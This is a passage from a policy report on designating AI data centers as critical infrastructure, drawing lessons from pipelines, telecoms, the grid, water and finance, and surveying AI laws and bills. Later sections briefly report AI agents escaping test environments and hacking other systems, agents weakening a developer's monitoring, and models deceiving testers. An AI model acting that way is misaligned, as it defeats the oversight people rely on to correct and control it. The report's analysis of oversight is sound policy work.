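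If a developer volunteered an alarming test result and CISA accepted it, CISA could not give the result to a regulator for use against the developer. CISA could warn the public about the danger but would have to protect the developer's identity. A state law that required the developer to publish its results would still apply, because sending them to CISA would not count as compliance.

### Whistleblowers and outside reviewers

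A CISA employee might read a developer's protected submission and conclude that the company was hiding a serious danger. The employee could lawfully take the submission to Congress, federal auditors or the department's inspector general. Under CISA's rules, an employee who went to Congress or the auditors would have to notify CISA in writing at the same time, and so could not stay anonymous within the agency. An employee who gave the submission to a reporter could be fired and imprisoned.

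The criminal penalty covers only federal employees, so an OpenAI engineer who revealed the same problem would not face it, but might still be sued over trade secrets or a confidentiality agreement. Federal trade secrets law protects people who confidentially report a suspected legal violation to an official or a lawyer, but a dangerous model may not break any law. California passed a law in 2025 that protects some developers' employees when they report catastrophic risks. However, a federal rule modeled on the chemical program would restrict both the engineer and any reporter who received the document.

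Outside reviewers would face different disclosure limits depending on who hired them. Specialists hired by CISA to examine a developer's protected submission would have to sign nondisclosure agreements and could not share what they learned without permission. Specialists hired by the developer would be bound only by their contract. Reviewers can be useful even when they can't publish everything. For example, METR, which evaluates AI models, read withheld parts of an Anthropic risk report and concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

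FERC's approach would be better for independent researchers than CISA's because it lets them apply for access. A university team could explain why it needed a developer's security records, sign an agreement and read them. But it could use them only for its stated purpose and discuss the protected details only with other approved readers, so other scientists would have to take its published conclusions on trust.

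## Has designation made other sectors safer?

American pipelines, telephone networks, electric utilities and water systems have counted as critical infrastructure since the Clinton directive of 1998. Attackers have hit all four since then, so these sectors offer some evidence of what the status does for security. They offer much less evidence of whether it protects the public from the facilities themselves, because the attackers were trying to steal from these systems or disrupt them.

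### Pipelines before and after Colonial

For nearly two decades, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) relied on voluntary guidelines for pipelines, even after Congress specifically authorized binding rules in 2007. The industry argued that it didn't need binding rules because its voluntary programs worked, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pipeline Security*.

There was little evidence that designation had made other sectors safer. In December 2018, GAO found that operators of at least 34 of the 100 highest-risk pipeline systems had not identified a single critical facility, perhaps partly because TSA's guidelines didn't clearly define one. TSA had too few staff to press them. Its pipeline security branch had six full-time staff that year and only one in 2014, according to E&E News' *TSA's oversight isn't ensuring pipeline security, GAO reports*.

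In May 2021, DarkSide, a criminal group based in Russia, broke into Colonial Pipeline's office computers through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. Colonial shut down 5,500 miles of pipeline for about a week to keep the attack from spreading to the systems that control the fuel. The pipeline carries roughly 45 percent of the East Coast's fuel, so drivers rushed to fill their tanks and many gas stations ran dry. The federal government declared a regional emergency. TSA had offered Colonial a voluntary cybersecurity review before the attack, but the company had put it off, citing the pandemic and an office move.

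TSA's first directive, on reporting and risk assessments, came later that month. A second, in July, ordered specific defenses against ransomware. Operators objected, and The Record reports that the backlash forced TSA to make the rules more flexible. Since 2022, TSA has specified the required results and let companies choose the methods. TSA's *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management* (2024) explains that a pipeline's control systems must be able to keep running safely after hackers have compromised its office network. Colonial had closed its pipeline because it couldn't be sure its control systems would stay safe.

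Companies must also restrict access, watch for intruders and promptly fix known software flaws. TSA approves each company's plan and can inspect its systems. Pipeline companies already have to report events "reasonably likely" to cause harm, including some near misses that CISA's proposed rule for all sectors would leave out.

These duties rest on an emergency power and lapse unless officials keep renewing them. DHS's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2025) lists ten versions of the two directives in a little over three years. In November 2024, TSA proposed a permanent rule that would apply to 115 of about 2,105 pipeline systems and facilities. It would cost their owners $580 million over ten years, or roughly $500,000 a year for each one. The duties still applied in January 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA*.

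The new duties probably make a repeat of Colonial less likely, since they deal with the weakness that turned a breach of office computers into a fuel shortage. Showing that they have prevented an attack is much harder, because Colonial was the only cyberattack of that scale on an American pipeline in about 20 years of voluntary guidance. If such attacks came at random once every 20 years on average, the chance of going five years without one would be more than 75%, even if the directives achieved nothing. TSA claims only a "potential reduction" in risk.

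### Telephone networks and Salt Typhoon

In 2024, American officials discovered that hackers working for China's Ministry of State Security had broken into telephone and internet companies. The group, known as Salt Typhoon, got into at least nine American networks, including those of AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile. According to Montgomery, it reached systems that carriers use for court-approved wiretaps and stole recordings of calls between senior officials. The FBI said in 2026 that the threat was "still very, very much ongoing".

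The communications sector had a lead agency, a coordinating council and a plan when the hackers got in, but no general federal rule set a minimum level of security for carriers' networks. In December 2024, the White House said that a single administrator account at one company had access to more than 100,000 routers. A rule on administrator accounts could have required the company to fix this basic weakness.

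The government soon lost its main way of finding out what else had gone wrong. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden created in 2021, brought officials and private experts together to investigate major hacks, much as other boards investigate plane crashes. It was examining Salt Typhoon in January 2025 when the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board's. The board never published its findings on the case.

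The Federal Communications Commission also withdrew its ruling on carrier security, which it had issued days before the board's dismissal. Under new leadership, it voted two to one in November to do so. The majority said that the ruling had misread the law and that carriers had already agreed to fix flaws faster, tighten access and hunt for intruders. Anna Gomez, the dissenting commissioner, objected that nobody could enforce those promises. The withdrawal left carriers with roughly the same federal security duties they had when the hackers got in.

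Designation and voluntary cooperation did not keep the Salt Typhoon hackers out of U.S. telecoms networks, but binding rules might not have either. Anne Neuberger, then a White House cybersecurity adviser, said British officials had told her that their telecoms rules would have helped them find and contain the hackers sooner. That is plausible because the British rules require monitoring, but the officials were assessing their own law, and Britain has also reported activity linked to Salt Typhoon.

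### Gunfire at a substation

In April 2013, gunmen fired on Pacific Gas and Electric's Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, after cutting telephone cables nearby. They disabled 17 large transformers and did about $15 million of damage. Repairs took nearly a month, but the utility rerouted power and avoided a major blackout.

Utilities already had binding standards for the security of their control systems, but no standard required them to protect a substation's transformers from gunfire. In March 2014, FERC gave NERC 90 days to write one, and FERC approved the result that November, 19 months after the shooting. The standard requires companies to identify substations whose loss could destabilize the grid or set off cascading blackouts, assess the threats to each one, and write a security plan. Outside reviewers check the choice of sites and the plan.

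Officials could act so quickly mainly because the 2005 reliability law had already given them the necessary powers and auditors. The critical infrastructure designation, which the telephone industry also had, provided neither.

The standard concentrates on substations whose loss could cause problems across the grid, so it can leave out a site that a whole county depends on. In December 2022, someone shot at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and about 45,000 homes and businesses lost power, some for days. Metcalf had suffered more damage with far less effect on customers. NERC reviewed the standard after the Moore County attack and did not recommend covering more substations. Concentrating on the wider grid may be a sensible use of a limited budget, but it leaves individual towns less protected than the grid as a whole.

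AI data centers could have a similar problem. A rule that covered only sites of national importance might leave out a smaller data center that a regional hospital network relies on.

### The lists of critical assets

The government has also struggled to identify which sites matter most. In 2003, the Department of Homeland Security asked states to list infrastructure whose loss would be catastrophic, but gave them little guidance. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Progress in Developing the National Asset Database* (2006) found that the resulting database included petting zoos, the Mule Day Parade and a bean festival. The department gave better instructions in 2004, but states still submitted a donut shop and a casket company.

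Officials kept every entry because they wanted the database to be comprehensive. By January 2006, they had marked 11,018 of its 77,069 assets as nationally significant and 32,631 as not significant, and had not decided about the rest. Indiana had more assets than New York, and Nebraska had more than California. New Mexico accounted for 553 of the 757 information technology assets, while Virginia, already a major internet hub, had 68.

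The classified list that Congress then required fared little better. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022) reports that nine of the 12 CISA officials and all ten infrastructure representatives it interviewed questioned the list's value. The representatives considered cyberattacks among the most common threats they faced, but the list didn't reflect those threats. No more than 14 of the 56 states and territories sent updates in any year from 2017. SC Media reported that lead agencies often had copies of the list but generally didn't use them. CISA has since told states they can nominate sites based on cyberattack scenarios.

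Even a short list of large AI data centers would need a clear purpose. The classified list helps officials decide which states get preparedness grants, but it places no duties on the companies that own the assets. An owner therefore has little reason to correct a mistake, and officials can't use the list to make a company fix something.

### What the lead agencies know

Lead agencies often don't know whether companies in their sectors follow their security advice. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2024) examined ransomware in manufacturing, energy, health care and transportation. None of the lead agencies had determined how widely companies had adopted the recommended defenses or fully assessed whether its own help was working. The FBI counted 870 critical infrastructure organizations hit by ransomware in 2022, in 14 of the 16 sectors. The true number was probably higher because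 reporting was mostly voluntary.

GAO made 11 recommendations, and agencies had fully carried out two by July 2026. The Department of Health and Human Services carried out one of them and now analyzes health care organizations' answers to a security self-assessment. The department reports that defenses against ransomware improved between 2024 and 2025, although the organizations that fill in the assessment may be more careful than those that don't.

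The Department of Transportation refused to measure adoption in its sector, arguing that the result would be only a snapshot and that it couldn't verify what companies volunteered. GAO replied that even a snapshot would give the department a starting point. Voluntary answers are indeed hard to verify, which is a good reason to require companies to report and to let inspectors check.

CISA was supposed to issue guidance to help lead agencies adjust to the duties they gained under a January 2021 law, but GAO found in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023) that CISA had set no timetable for it. CISA paused much of the work in 2025 for President Trump's policy review and now expects to finish in March 2027, more than six years after the law passed. GAO reports that the same review has delayed new assessments of the risks that AI poses within each sector. A lead agency for AI data centers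 would join a system in which existing lead agencies still lack complete guidance on their duties.

### Did binding rules do better?

The water sector is the closest example of an industry that is designated as critical infrastructure but has few binding security rules. Hinchman (2026), in *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, told Congress that efforts to improve cybersecurity at the country's nearly 170,000 drinking water and wastewater systems are voluntary. Many systems lack basic precautions, such as changing default passwords. In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran broke into a Pennsylvania water system, and workers had to run part of it by hand.

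The Environmental Protection Agency tried to go further in March 2023 by telling states to check cybersecurity when they inspected drinking water systems. Three states and two industry groups challenged the policy in court, and the agency withdrew it that October. The agency has since found significant limits on its power to close cybersecurity gaps, particularly at wastewater plants and small drinking water systems. Water had been a designated sector for 25 years, but the agency still lacked clear authority to require cybersecurity precautions.

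Electric utilities have had binding cybersecurity standards for well over a decade, but hackers have got into the power industry too. Montgomery told Congress that another Chinese campaign, Volt Typhoon, had infiltrated energy grids, water systems and transportation systems, apparently to cause disruption in a future crisis. Public accounts don't show how many of the intrusions reached equipment that the standards cover. Electric utilities also tend to be larger and richer than water systems, so they might have better security even without the rules.

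Counting incidents would not settle the question either. A new reporting duty raises the number of recorded attacks, because companies must disclose events they used to keep quiet. Officials also tend to impose rules after an unusually bad year, and the next few years will often look better whatever they do. Prevented attacks are harder to count than successful ones, because an intruder who gives up at a locked account leaves little trace. The chemical security program's 13 watchlist matches are a rare case in which officials could count something they had caught, but nobody knows whether any of the 13 people was planning an attack.

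It is easier to find out whether companies have taken precautions that experts expect to work, and binding rules do clearly better on this measure. TSA approves pipeline companies' security plans, so it has evidence of which companies have separated their office networks from their pipeline controls. Outside reviewers check the plans for the most important substations. In the sectors that GAO examined for ransomware, the lead agencies mostly couldn't say what companies had done.

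Binding rules also take time that companies could spend on security. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) found that 80 of 117 federal cybersecurity regulations had the same kind of reporting requirement as at least one other.

The rules that followed the Colonial and Metcalf attacks were written to prevent similar attacks. An AI law passed after a disaster would probably also focus on preventing a repeat. If someone stole a model, for example, Congress might require better locks and logins at every large data center but set no rules on what developers may release.

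## Would designation shield AI companies from rivals, states and critics?

Governments often impose binding rules on critical infrastructure only after an attack or an accident, but companies can use the status much sooner. Some have cited it in disputes with local officials, and legislators have used it to raise the penalties for protesters. This matters for safety oversight because no federal agency has general power over AI models, so much of the outside pressure on developers comes from states, journalists and campaigners.

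### Protesters and trespass laws

After mass protests against the Dakota Access oil pipeline in 2016, states began raising the penalties for trespassing on or damaging critical infrastructure. Inside Climate News' *Driven by Industry, More States Are Passing Tough Laws* reported that 15 states had passed such laws within four years, with backing from the oil and gas industry.

Florida's *Fla. Stat. 812.141* makes it a felony, punishable by up to five years in prison, to willfully enter a fenced or posted site without permission. West Virginia's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Act* is milder. Trespassers face a fine or up to a year in jail, and the law exempts protest and picketing. Anyone who paid the trespassers may have to cover the damage.

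Neither statute lists data centers, nor does Montana Code Annotated's *82-1-601. Definitions* (2025). Wyoming's legislature passed a bill in 2018 that listed them, but the governor vetoed it. AP's *Critical Infrastructure Bill Passes Wyoming Legislature* reported that the bill would also have allowed fines of up to $100,000 for organizations that sponsored an action against a site.

State legislators are moving closer to covering data centers in critical infrastructure law. In May 2026, Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 1033* (2026) added "data network internet facilities" to one of the state's definitions of critical infrastructure, though not to the one it uses for trespass. Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 743* (2026) made it a felony to seriously damage an information technology system used for critical infrastructure. Virginia DCJS (2026), the state's criminal justice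 department, lists the measure among the year's new laws. Whether it protects an AI data center depends on a definition elsewhere in the state code.

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, has gone furthest. The draft *Critical Infrastructure Security Act* explicitly names data centers and suggests up to 15 years in prison for stealing "critical infrastructure information", which includes nonpublic details of a site's vulnerabilities. The maximum rises to 20 years if the loss is valued at $25,000 or more, or if the theft foreseeably threatens human life or an essential service. Anyone who possesses such information with reason to believe it was stolen commits the same offense, so a reporter holding a leaked security test of Abilene could face a charge. The drafters wrote that journalism and peaceful advocacy should not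 become crimes merely for happening near critical infrastructure, but the bill's own protections are narrow. The text refers to a section 14 but ends at section 12, so the drafters may have meant to include more exceptions.

A federal sector label would not add data centers to any state's list of critical infrastructure. But state legislators sometimes use federal lists. West Virginia and Montana, for example, both protect chemical plants that the old federal security program regulated. If Congress created a list of AI data centers, states could adopt it in the same way.

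These laws could affect people who investigate data centers as well as people who block their gates. In 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center used aerial photographs to count 35 gas turbines at xAI's data center in Memphis, when the company had applied for a permit to run 15. Louisiana Legislature's *Act 804 (HB 429)* (2026) treats flying a drone over critical infrastructure as unauthorized entry. A Louisiana resident who photographed turbines by drone could be committing a crime if the site were designated critical infrastructure. If prosecutors proved an intent to coerce the public or the government, the offense would be terrorism, punishable by five to 20 years at hard labor.

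The effect of critical infrastructure laws on protesters is hard to measure so far. During protests against a police training center in Atlanta, a critic of the laws told the Institute for Public Accuracy that nobody had yet been convicted, but that the people charged had still suffered (*"Critical Infrastructure" Laws vs. Protests for Environmental Justice and Police Accountability*). Most critics of AI models never go near a data center, and those who do can still protest on the public road outside.

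Police are already watching some of these critics without any new designation. *The AI boom is turning public meetings into crime scenes*, a column in The Blaze, described a Philadelphia police bulletin, obtained by The Intercept, on monitoring social media posts against data centers. In it, police warned that violent extremists were "likely interested" in attacking the sites, but conceded that they had no specific information about any plans.

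### The essential worker list and local bans

The best example of companies using critical infrastructure status against local governments comes from 2020, when CISA issued an advisory list of essential workers. Some states built the federal sectors into their closure rules, including California, which exempted people who worked in those sectors from its stay-at-home order.

Alameda County nevertheless kept Tesla's car factory in Fremont closed. In May 2020 Tesla sued, arguing that the state's order let the factory operate because it belonged to a critical sector. The company restarted production before any court ruled, then dropped the suit after the county agreed to let the factory reopen. CISA had added gun shops to its list on March 28, and within days New Jersey's governor, who had closed them, cited the federal guidance in letting them reopen.

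CISA's 2020 list also included data center operators and their engineers. An AI company could make a similar argument if a state ordered it to halt a dangerous training run. The argument would probably fail if the state's law covered AI data centers by name, but it could succeed if the state had copied an exemption for critical infrastructure into its emergency rules.

Companies have reason to seek help against local governments. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* reports that on November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. In August, McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026) counted more than 100 local governments with bans or restrictions and estimated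 that these had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects. New York had imposed the first statewide moratorium on the largest data centers, and Texas had paused new grid connections for data centers while it audited its grid operator.

In October, OpenAI, the investment company Blackstone and the Japanese investor SoftBank formed a lobbying group, the American Infrastructure Alliance. *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group* (Cawley, 2026) reported that the group's first job is to stop states from blocking AI data centers.

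Designating AI data centers as critical infrastructure would not by itself shield companies from state law, because only Congress, or an agency acting under a statute, can override state law. Congress has done this for interstate gas pipelines. Once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves a route, the pipeline company can take land along it, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that this includes land a state owns. But FERC also regulates what the company charges. Data center companies that won similar power over towns might have to accept a federal license in return.

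Some legislators have tried to offer the benefits with lighter conditions. The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1521* (2026) would have required risk management policies where AI controls critical infrastructure, but it would also have overridden local rules and given companies legal protection if they met certain conditions. In Congress, the Protect American AI Act would have exempted data centers from environmental reviews and given opponents 90 days to challenge a permit. Earthjustice's *How We Rallied a Big Coalition to Stop a Shady Data Center* reports that more than 130 organizations signed a letter against the bill in less than a day, and the House Judiciary Committee then withdrew the bill. Earthjustice campaigned against the bill, so its account is partisan, but Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, also opposed special treatment for the industry.

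Federal lawmakers could also side with residents. In December, Representative Debbie Dingell introduced a bill that would require data centers to get a federal permit, disclose the resources they expect to use, and pay for the power and water infrastructure they need. The bill would let residents comment before officials decide on a permit, according to Edwards (2026), in *New data center bill would shield households from higher electricity, water bills*.

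### Permits, power and public money

Data centers already receive considerable government help without a critical infrastructure sector of their own. The National Conference of State Legislatures found that 38 states offer them tax incentives. In July 2025, Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data center projects and find ways to finance them. Projects could qualify by committing at least $500 million or adding more than 100 megawatts of demand to the grid.

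The national security argument for helping data centers is also well established. On April 20, 2026, Trump signed several determinations under section 303 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government support an industry with purchases and financing. In the one on coal, *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act*, he wrote that without coal power the country would lack electricity for "emerging technologies, such as artificial intelligence". Two others cover grid equipment, such as transformers and transmission lines, and large energy projects, including site preparation and permitting. Neither mentions data centers, though both could help supply them. In all three, Trump waived the act's usual requirements for this kind of support.

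Foley & Lardner's *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy* points out that the determinations impose no requirements on companies. Their value depends on what the Energy Department spends, and ENR's *Trump taps Defense Production Act to address grid equipment energy project bottlenecks* notes that they came with no projects, budget or timetable. They show that a president can declare power for AI essential to national defense without asking anything of AI developers in return.

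A sector label would probably add little to these programs. It might help an owner get exempted from power cuts, and some proposed benefits would depend directly on designation. One Senate bill, backed by Senator Tom Cotton, would let private owners of critical infrastructure use anti-drone systems against credible threats. The Daily Caller News Foundation linked the bill to a question from Larry Fink, chief executive of the investment company BlackRock, about how to protect one-gigawatt data centers that cost $50 billion or more. Asking for such protection is reasonable after the Iranian strikes on Amazon's sites, though armed private defenses could endanger aircraft and neighbors.

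State support is already shrinking for political reasons. Lawmakers in at least 28 states proposed changes to their data center tax incentives in 2026, according to the North Dakota Legislative Council (2026). Designation would give companies another argument for keeping the incentives, but lawmakers could also ask why an essential industry needs a subsidy.

### Smaller rivals

Rules that cost every company about the same amount favor big ones. TSA's proposed pipeline rule would cost each owner roughly $500,000 a year. That would be 0.005 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 10 percent for a startup with $5 million.

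Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, offers some evidence of the effect. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside technology companies that websites use, for example to place advertisements. In the week after the law took effect in May 2018, websites used 15 percent fewer of these companies, and the market became 17 percent more concentrated. Websites seem to have dropped smaller suppliers first and kept larger ones such as Google.

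Duties on data centers would probably have a weaker effect, because few small companies own a large one. A gigawatt site that costs $40 billion and lasts five years works out to about $8 billion a year, so another $500,000 would barely change the rent a startup pays there. Britain's threshold of 1 megawatt is more likely to hurt small operators. MichiganVotes' *2026 House Bill 5849* (2026) describes a Michigan proposal to require certain data centers to run cybersecurity programs and plan for disasters, with civil penalties for failing. How much it would help the largest owners depends on which sites it covers.

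Safety duties placed directly on developers could be harder on startups, since testing a model for dangerous abilities takes specialists whatever the size of the company. Lawmakers can limit this by exempting developers below a certain level of computing power or revenue. Government aid may do more than compliance costs to entrench the largest companies, since most rivals can't afford the $500 million project needed to qualify for faster permits.

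### A company too important to punish

In 2012 the bank HSBC admitted it had failed to stop Mexican drug cartels from laundering money through its accounts. The Justice Department settled for $1.9 billion and did not prosecute. Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee reported in 2016 that the department's leaders had overruled prosecutors who wanted to charge the bank, partly out of fear of the effect on the financial system.

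An AI developer could become just as hard to punish if hospitals, banks and the military relied on its models. But refusing it a designation would not make those customers any less dependent. Regulators can reduce the problem by making that dependence less dangerous. Since the financial crisis, the largest American banks have had to write plans for failing without a government rescue. Regulators could similarly require a developer to plan how its customers would cope if it withdrew a model.

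Officials who depend on a company don't always treat it gently. The Pentagon was relying on Anthropic's models when it threatened the company over its safety restrictions. The dispute also suggests a risk that a government that depends on a model will press its developer to remove safeguards.

### MetLife and the clearing houses

Finance offers the best evidence that officially designating a company as important can bring real supervision. In 2010 Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators that can put a nonbank company under Federal Reserve supervision if its distress, or the nature of its activities, could threaten the country's financial stability. The company then faces stricter requirements, which may include rules on how much capital it must hold.

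The council designated the insurers AIG and Prudential and the lender GE Capital in 2013, and the insurer MetLife in December 2014. MetLife sued within weeks. In March 2016, a federal judge canceled its designation because the council had not assessed how likely MetLife was to get into financial trouble and had refused to consider what the status would cost the company. The council ended GE Capital's designation that June, after the company had sold most of its business, then AIG's in 2017 and Prudential's, the last of the four, in 2018.

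The companies acted as though the burden of supervision outweighed the prestige. An AI company could try to avoid supervision, as GE did, by spreading its chips across sites that each fall below a threshold, although that would be expensive for training that needs thousands of chips close together. MetLife's victory also shows that a regulator who designates companies one at a time has to defend each decision in court. Congress could avoid much of that litigation by writing the threshold into the statute, as it did for large banks.

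By contrast, none of the eight payment and clearing organizations that the council designated in 2012 went to court to escape designation. These organizations, which process transactions between financial companies, too faced stricter supervision, but the law also let the Federal Reserve offer them accounts and emergency loans.

### What the companies have said

These cases suggest that companies resist designations that bring duties and welcome those that bring benefits. The record in other industries mostly fits.

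| Companies | What the status brought | Response |
|---|---|---|
| MetLife | Federal Reserve supervision | Sued and won |
| Clearing organizations | Stricter supervision and possible access to the Federal Reserve | Accepted it |
| Pipeline operators before 2021 | Voluntary guidelines | Opposed binding rules |
| British data center operators in 2024 | Priority help and no duties | The operator Equinix and the trade group techUK welcomed it |
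| Chemical companies in 2023 | Inspections, and checks of staff against the terrorist watchlist | Asked Congress to renew the program |

Chemical companies are an exception, since they lobbied to keep binding duties. They had already paid for their fences and alarms, and only the government could check their workers against the watchlist. Companies may therefore accept duties that they already meet, or that come with a service only the government can provide.

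AI companies have so far used their national importance mainly to ask for help. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) estimated that the American AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts of power by 2028. It proposed leasing military and Energy Department land to data center builders, which would avoid state and local zoning, and requiring utilities to connect projects critical to national security. Anthropic also asked for faster environmental reviews and loan guarantees for makers of grid equipment. The paper was about energy, so it is poor evidence of what Anthropic thinks about safety duties. Earlier that year, OpenAI asked the White House to relieve companies of state AI laws if they voluntarily worked with the federal government.

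Both companies have also taken positions on actual duties. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed a California bill that required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, noting that it already followed many of the bill's practices. OpenAI had asked the governor to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed up to similar federal or European ones. Anthropic's support is an exception to the idea that companies want only benefits, though, like the chemical companies, it was backing duties that would change little about how it worked.

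Data center operators have spoken more cautiously. Brad Teitz of the Data Center Coalition, a trade association, said the industry was open to reasonable state regulation, according to CSG Midwest's *Carrying the load* (2026).

None of this shows how AI companies would respond to a designation that let officials test their models or stop a release. The main American proposals contain no such powers, so developers have had little reason to fight them. If Congress added those powers, it could make them easier for companies to accept by tying them to something the companies want, such as faster grid connections. Trump's permitting order and the April determinations make that bargain harder because they already offer much of this help.

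## Would the rules reach the AI developer, and what would a law have to add?

Critical infrastructure duties usually fall on a data center's operator, while the developer decides how to test a model and when to release it. One company may fill both roles, or several may share them, so the same designation could have different effects at different data centers.

### Who would get the duties

Meta both operates the Prometheus data center and develops AI models, so a duty on the operator would reach the developer there. But a statute that only required Meta to secure the building, report break-ins and prepare for power failures would leave it as free as before to decide what to release. Congress could add duties about the models and apply them to the same company.

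An AI developer may not own the data center it uses. In October 2025, Meta announced that funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital would own 80 percent of its Hyperion data center in Louisiana, and that Meta would lease the site. If a law put duties on owners, most of the responsibility for Hyperion would fall on an investor that doesn't train models.

At the Abilene data center, the duties would fall on Oracle. If OpenAI's tests showed that a model there was deceiving its testers, Oracle could follow every rule without knowing about it.

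Congress could require Oracle to check on its tenants, much as banks must check their customers for signs of money laundering. But banks can see their customers' payments, while Oracle would have to ask OpenAI for evidence and would have little expertise to judge it. Oracle would also have a commercial reason not to press OpenAI, one of its largest customers.

Rules for individual sites fit worst when a developer serves one model from many places. Anthropic uses Amazon's New Carlisle site and part of Colossus 2, and cloud companies also offer its models from data centers abroad. Suppose a developer ran a model at twelve equal sites in five countries. If one government closed a site, the other eleven could serve all the customers by each doing about 9 percent more work. Under infrastructure law, each country's regulator would receive reports of break-ins and outages at the sites it supervised.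 If the model began giving dangerous advice, it would do so at all twelve sites, but none of the operators would have a reportable incident.

AI laws can avoid this problem by putting duties on whoever develops the model or offers it to customers. The European Union's AI Act, for example, covers a developer that sells a model in Europe even if all its chips are in Texas.

### What AI law already requires

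The AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack, so it has a duty concerning the data center's security even if it rents the computers.

Officials have been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. The European Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

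Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers what happens in a laboratory. It excludes research, testing and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market. Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. When the Commission asked the two companies how they contain and test their models, some lawyers replied that the research exclusion puts such tests outside the Act (The Next Web, 2026, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*). The Commission has a decent counterargument. The exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and the hacked systems were real, although the developers had not meant to test on them. The Commission may soon have to take a position, since Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations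 of both companies as soon as that month.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can count as an incident if it happens outside a test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. SB 53 comes much closer than CIRCIA to covering the OpenAI agents that weakened the company's monitoring, though OpenAI could still dispute whether the risk was materially higher. The law doesn't let state officials test a model or stop its release.

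New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, sets a faster reporting deadline of 72 hours. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York already require developers to publish summaries of their tests. Illinois has a similar statute, and Massachusetts legislators have considered going further by requiring large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months. Anthropic disagrees with Google and OpenAI over that proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

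At the federal level, companies have made promises instead. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before they know the standards. The deadlines put into practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September, so a company that missed one would mainly risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure.

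The six companies include most of the leading American developers, but not Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle, which own three of the five largest AI data centers. The Accord therefore covers OpenAI but not the company that runs the Abilene site, which is the opposite of the gap in infrastructure law.

### What outside access showed

The evaluator METR has shown what outsiders can learn when a developer gives them access. In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the report covered misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment means a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

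Anthropic judged that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. In October, METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do that much harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. This reassurance is temporary, because developers keep making their models more capable.

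METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some of its doubts came from examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public.

An inspector at a data center would have found none of this, because METR relied on documents that Anthropic agreed to share. METR (2026) also depended on Anthropic's cooperation earlier in the year, when it reviewed an unredacted version of the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in a pilot study of the AI agents that developers use internally, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Voluntary access has produced useful results, but a developer with something to hide could refuse it.

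### The bills in Congress

Congress could make such access compulsory. The main proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July. It would create an under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department to oversee developers.

Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published on October 16. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that critics thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

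Both bills regulate developers directly, whether or not a data center has been designated. A designation law meant to support safety oversight would need to settle many of the same questions, so the bills are a useful guide to what it should contain.

### Which companies to cover

The FRONTIER Act would cover any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether it owned the computers or rented them. At full speed, the 100,000 chips in the earlier example would reach that threshold in about 12 days. Companies would have heavier duties if they had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The heaviest duties would start at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

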